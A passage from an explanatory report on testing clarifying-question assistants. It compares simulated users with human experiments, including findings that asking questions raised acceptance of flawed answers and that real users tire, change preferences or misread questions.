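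When the assistant asked questions, people accepted more answers, both correct and flawed, but became no better or worse at telling them apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed answers was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. People accepted 60% of flawed answers when the flaw was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in a part the assistant had not asked about.

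Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled, so they check the assistant's answer less. Or the assistant's answer may look more convincing because it follows the preference they have just stated. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant followed participants' choices where it had asked a question and picked an option at random where it hadn't. For the same reason, some of the extra satisfaction may have come from better recommendations and not from the questions.

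This experiment shows that when researchers test with people to check results from simulated users, they need to interpret people's approval carefully. People may prefer an assistant that asks questions partly because they feel understood and read its answers less closely. A judge that compares the final answer with a hidden profile avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the conversation would have reassured a real user.

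The experiment can't show how much people volunteer, because participants sent requests that the researchers had written and answered each question by choosing between two options. They also didn't have to use the lock or stay at the hotel they accepted, so they may have checked less carefully than they would in real life.

### What passive users lack

The passive user has a settled preference and recognizes it at once when asked. Park and colleagues give the example of someone who wants help with an email and might not respond well to "Is this a polite email or not?" but may find it easier to say whether the email should begin with a greeting or go straight to the subject. A test with a passive user could score the politeness question higher, even though people may find it harder to answer. If politeness is in the hidden profile, that question gets an accurate answer, while the question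 about the greeting may match nothing and get "no strong preference".

Preferences can also change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that *PrefDisco* does not cover this, and that its simulated users may miss some of the complexity of how people express what they want. The picture experiment kept the target fixed by leaving the photograph on the screen. Someone designing a poster has no such reference and may discover what they want only when they see a draft. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people still asked for a different option in 11% of cases after answering two questions. Some of these requests probably concerned the part the assistant had not asked about, but others may have come from people who changed their minds when they saw a concrete plan.

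People sometimes misread questions or aren't sure of the answer. Participants in the picture experiment wrote replies such as "I think maybe gothic revival" about things they could see. A language model playing a patient without medical training will usually understand a question full of medical terms, even if its prompt says the patient wouldn't. An assistant that asks confusing questions may therefore score just as well in a simulated test but do much worse with real people.

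Finally, people get tired or decide that they have said enough. Participants in the picture experiment could answer up to 15 questions per round and expected to be paid more for a good result, yet the median was three answers, and the middle half of rounds had between one and five. The five turns allowed in *PrefDisco* are fairly generous by comparison, although the tasks differ and the experiment's participants had already written long requests. An assistant that asked its best question fourth could score well with a patient simulated user, but in at least half of the experiment's rounds it would not have got an answer to that question.
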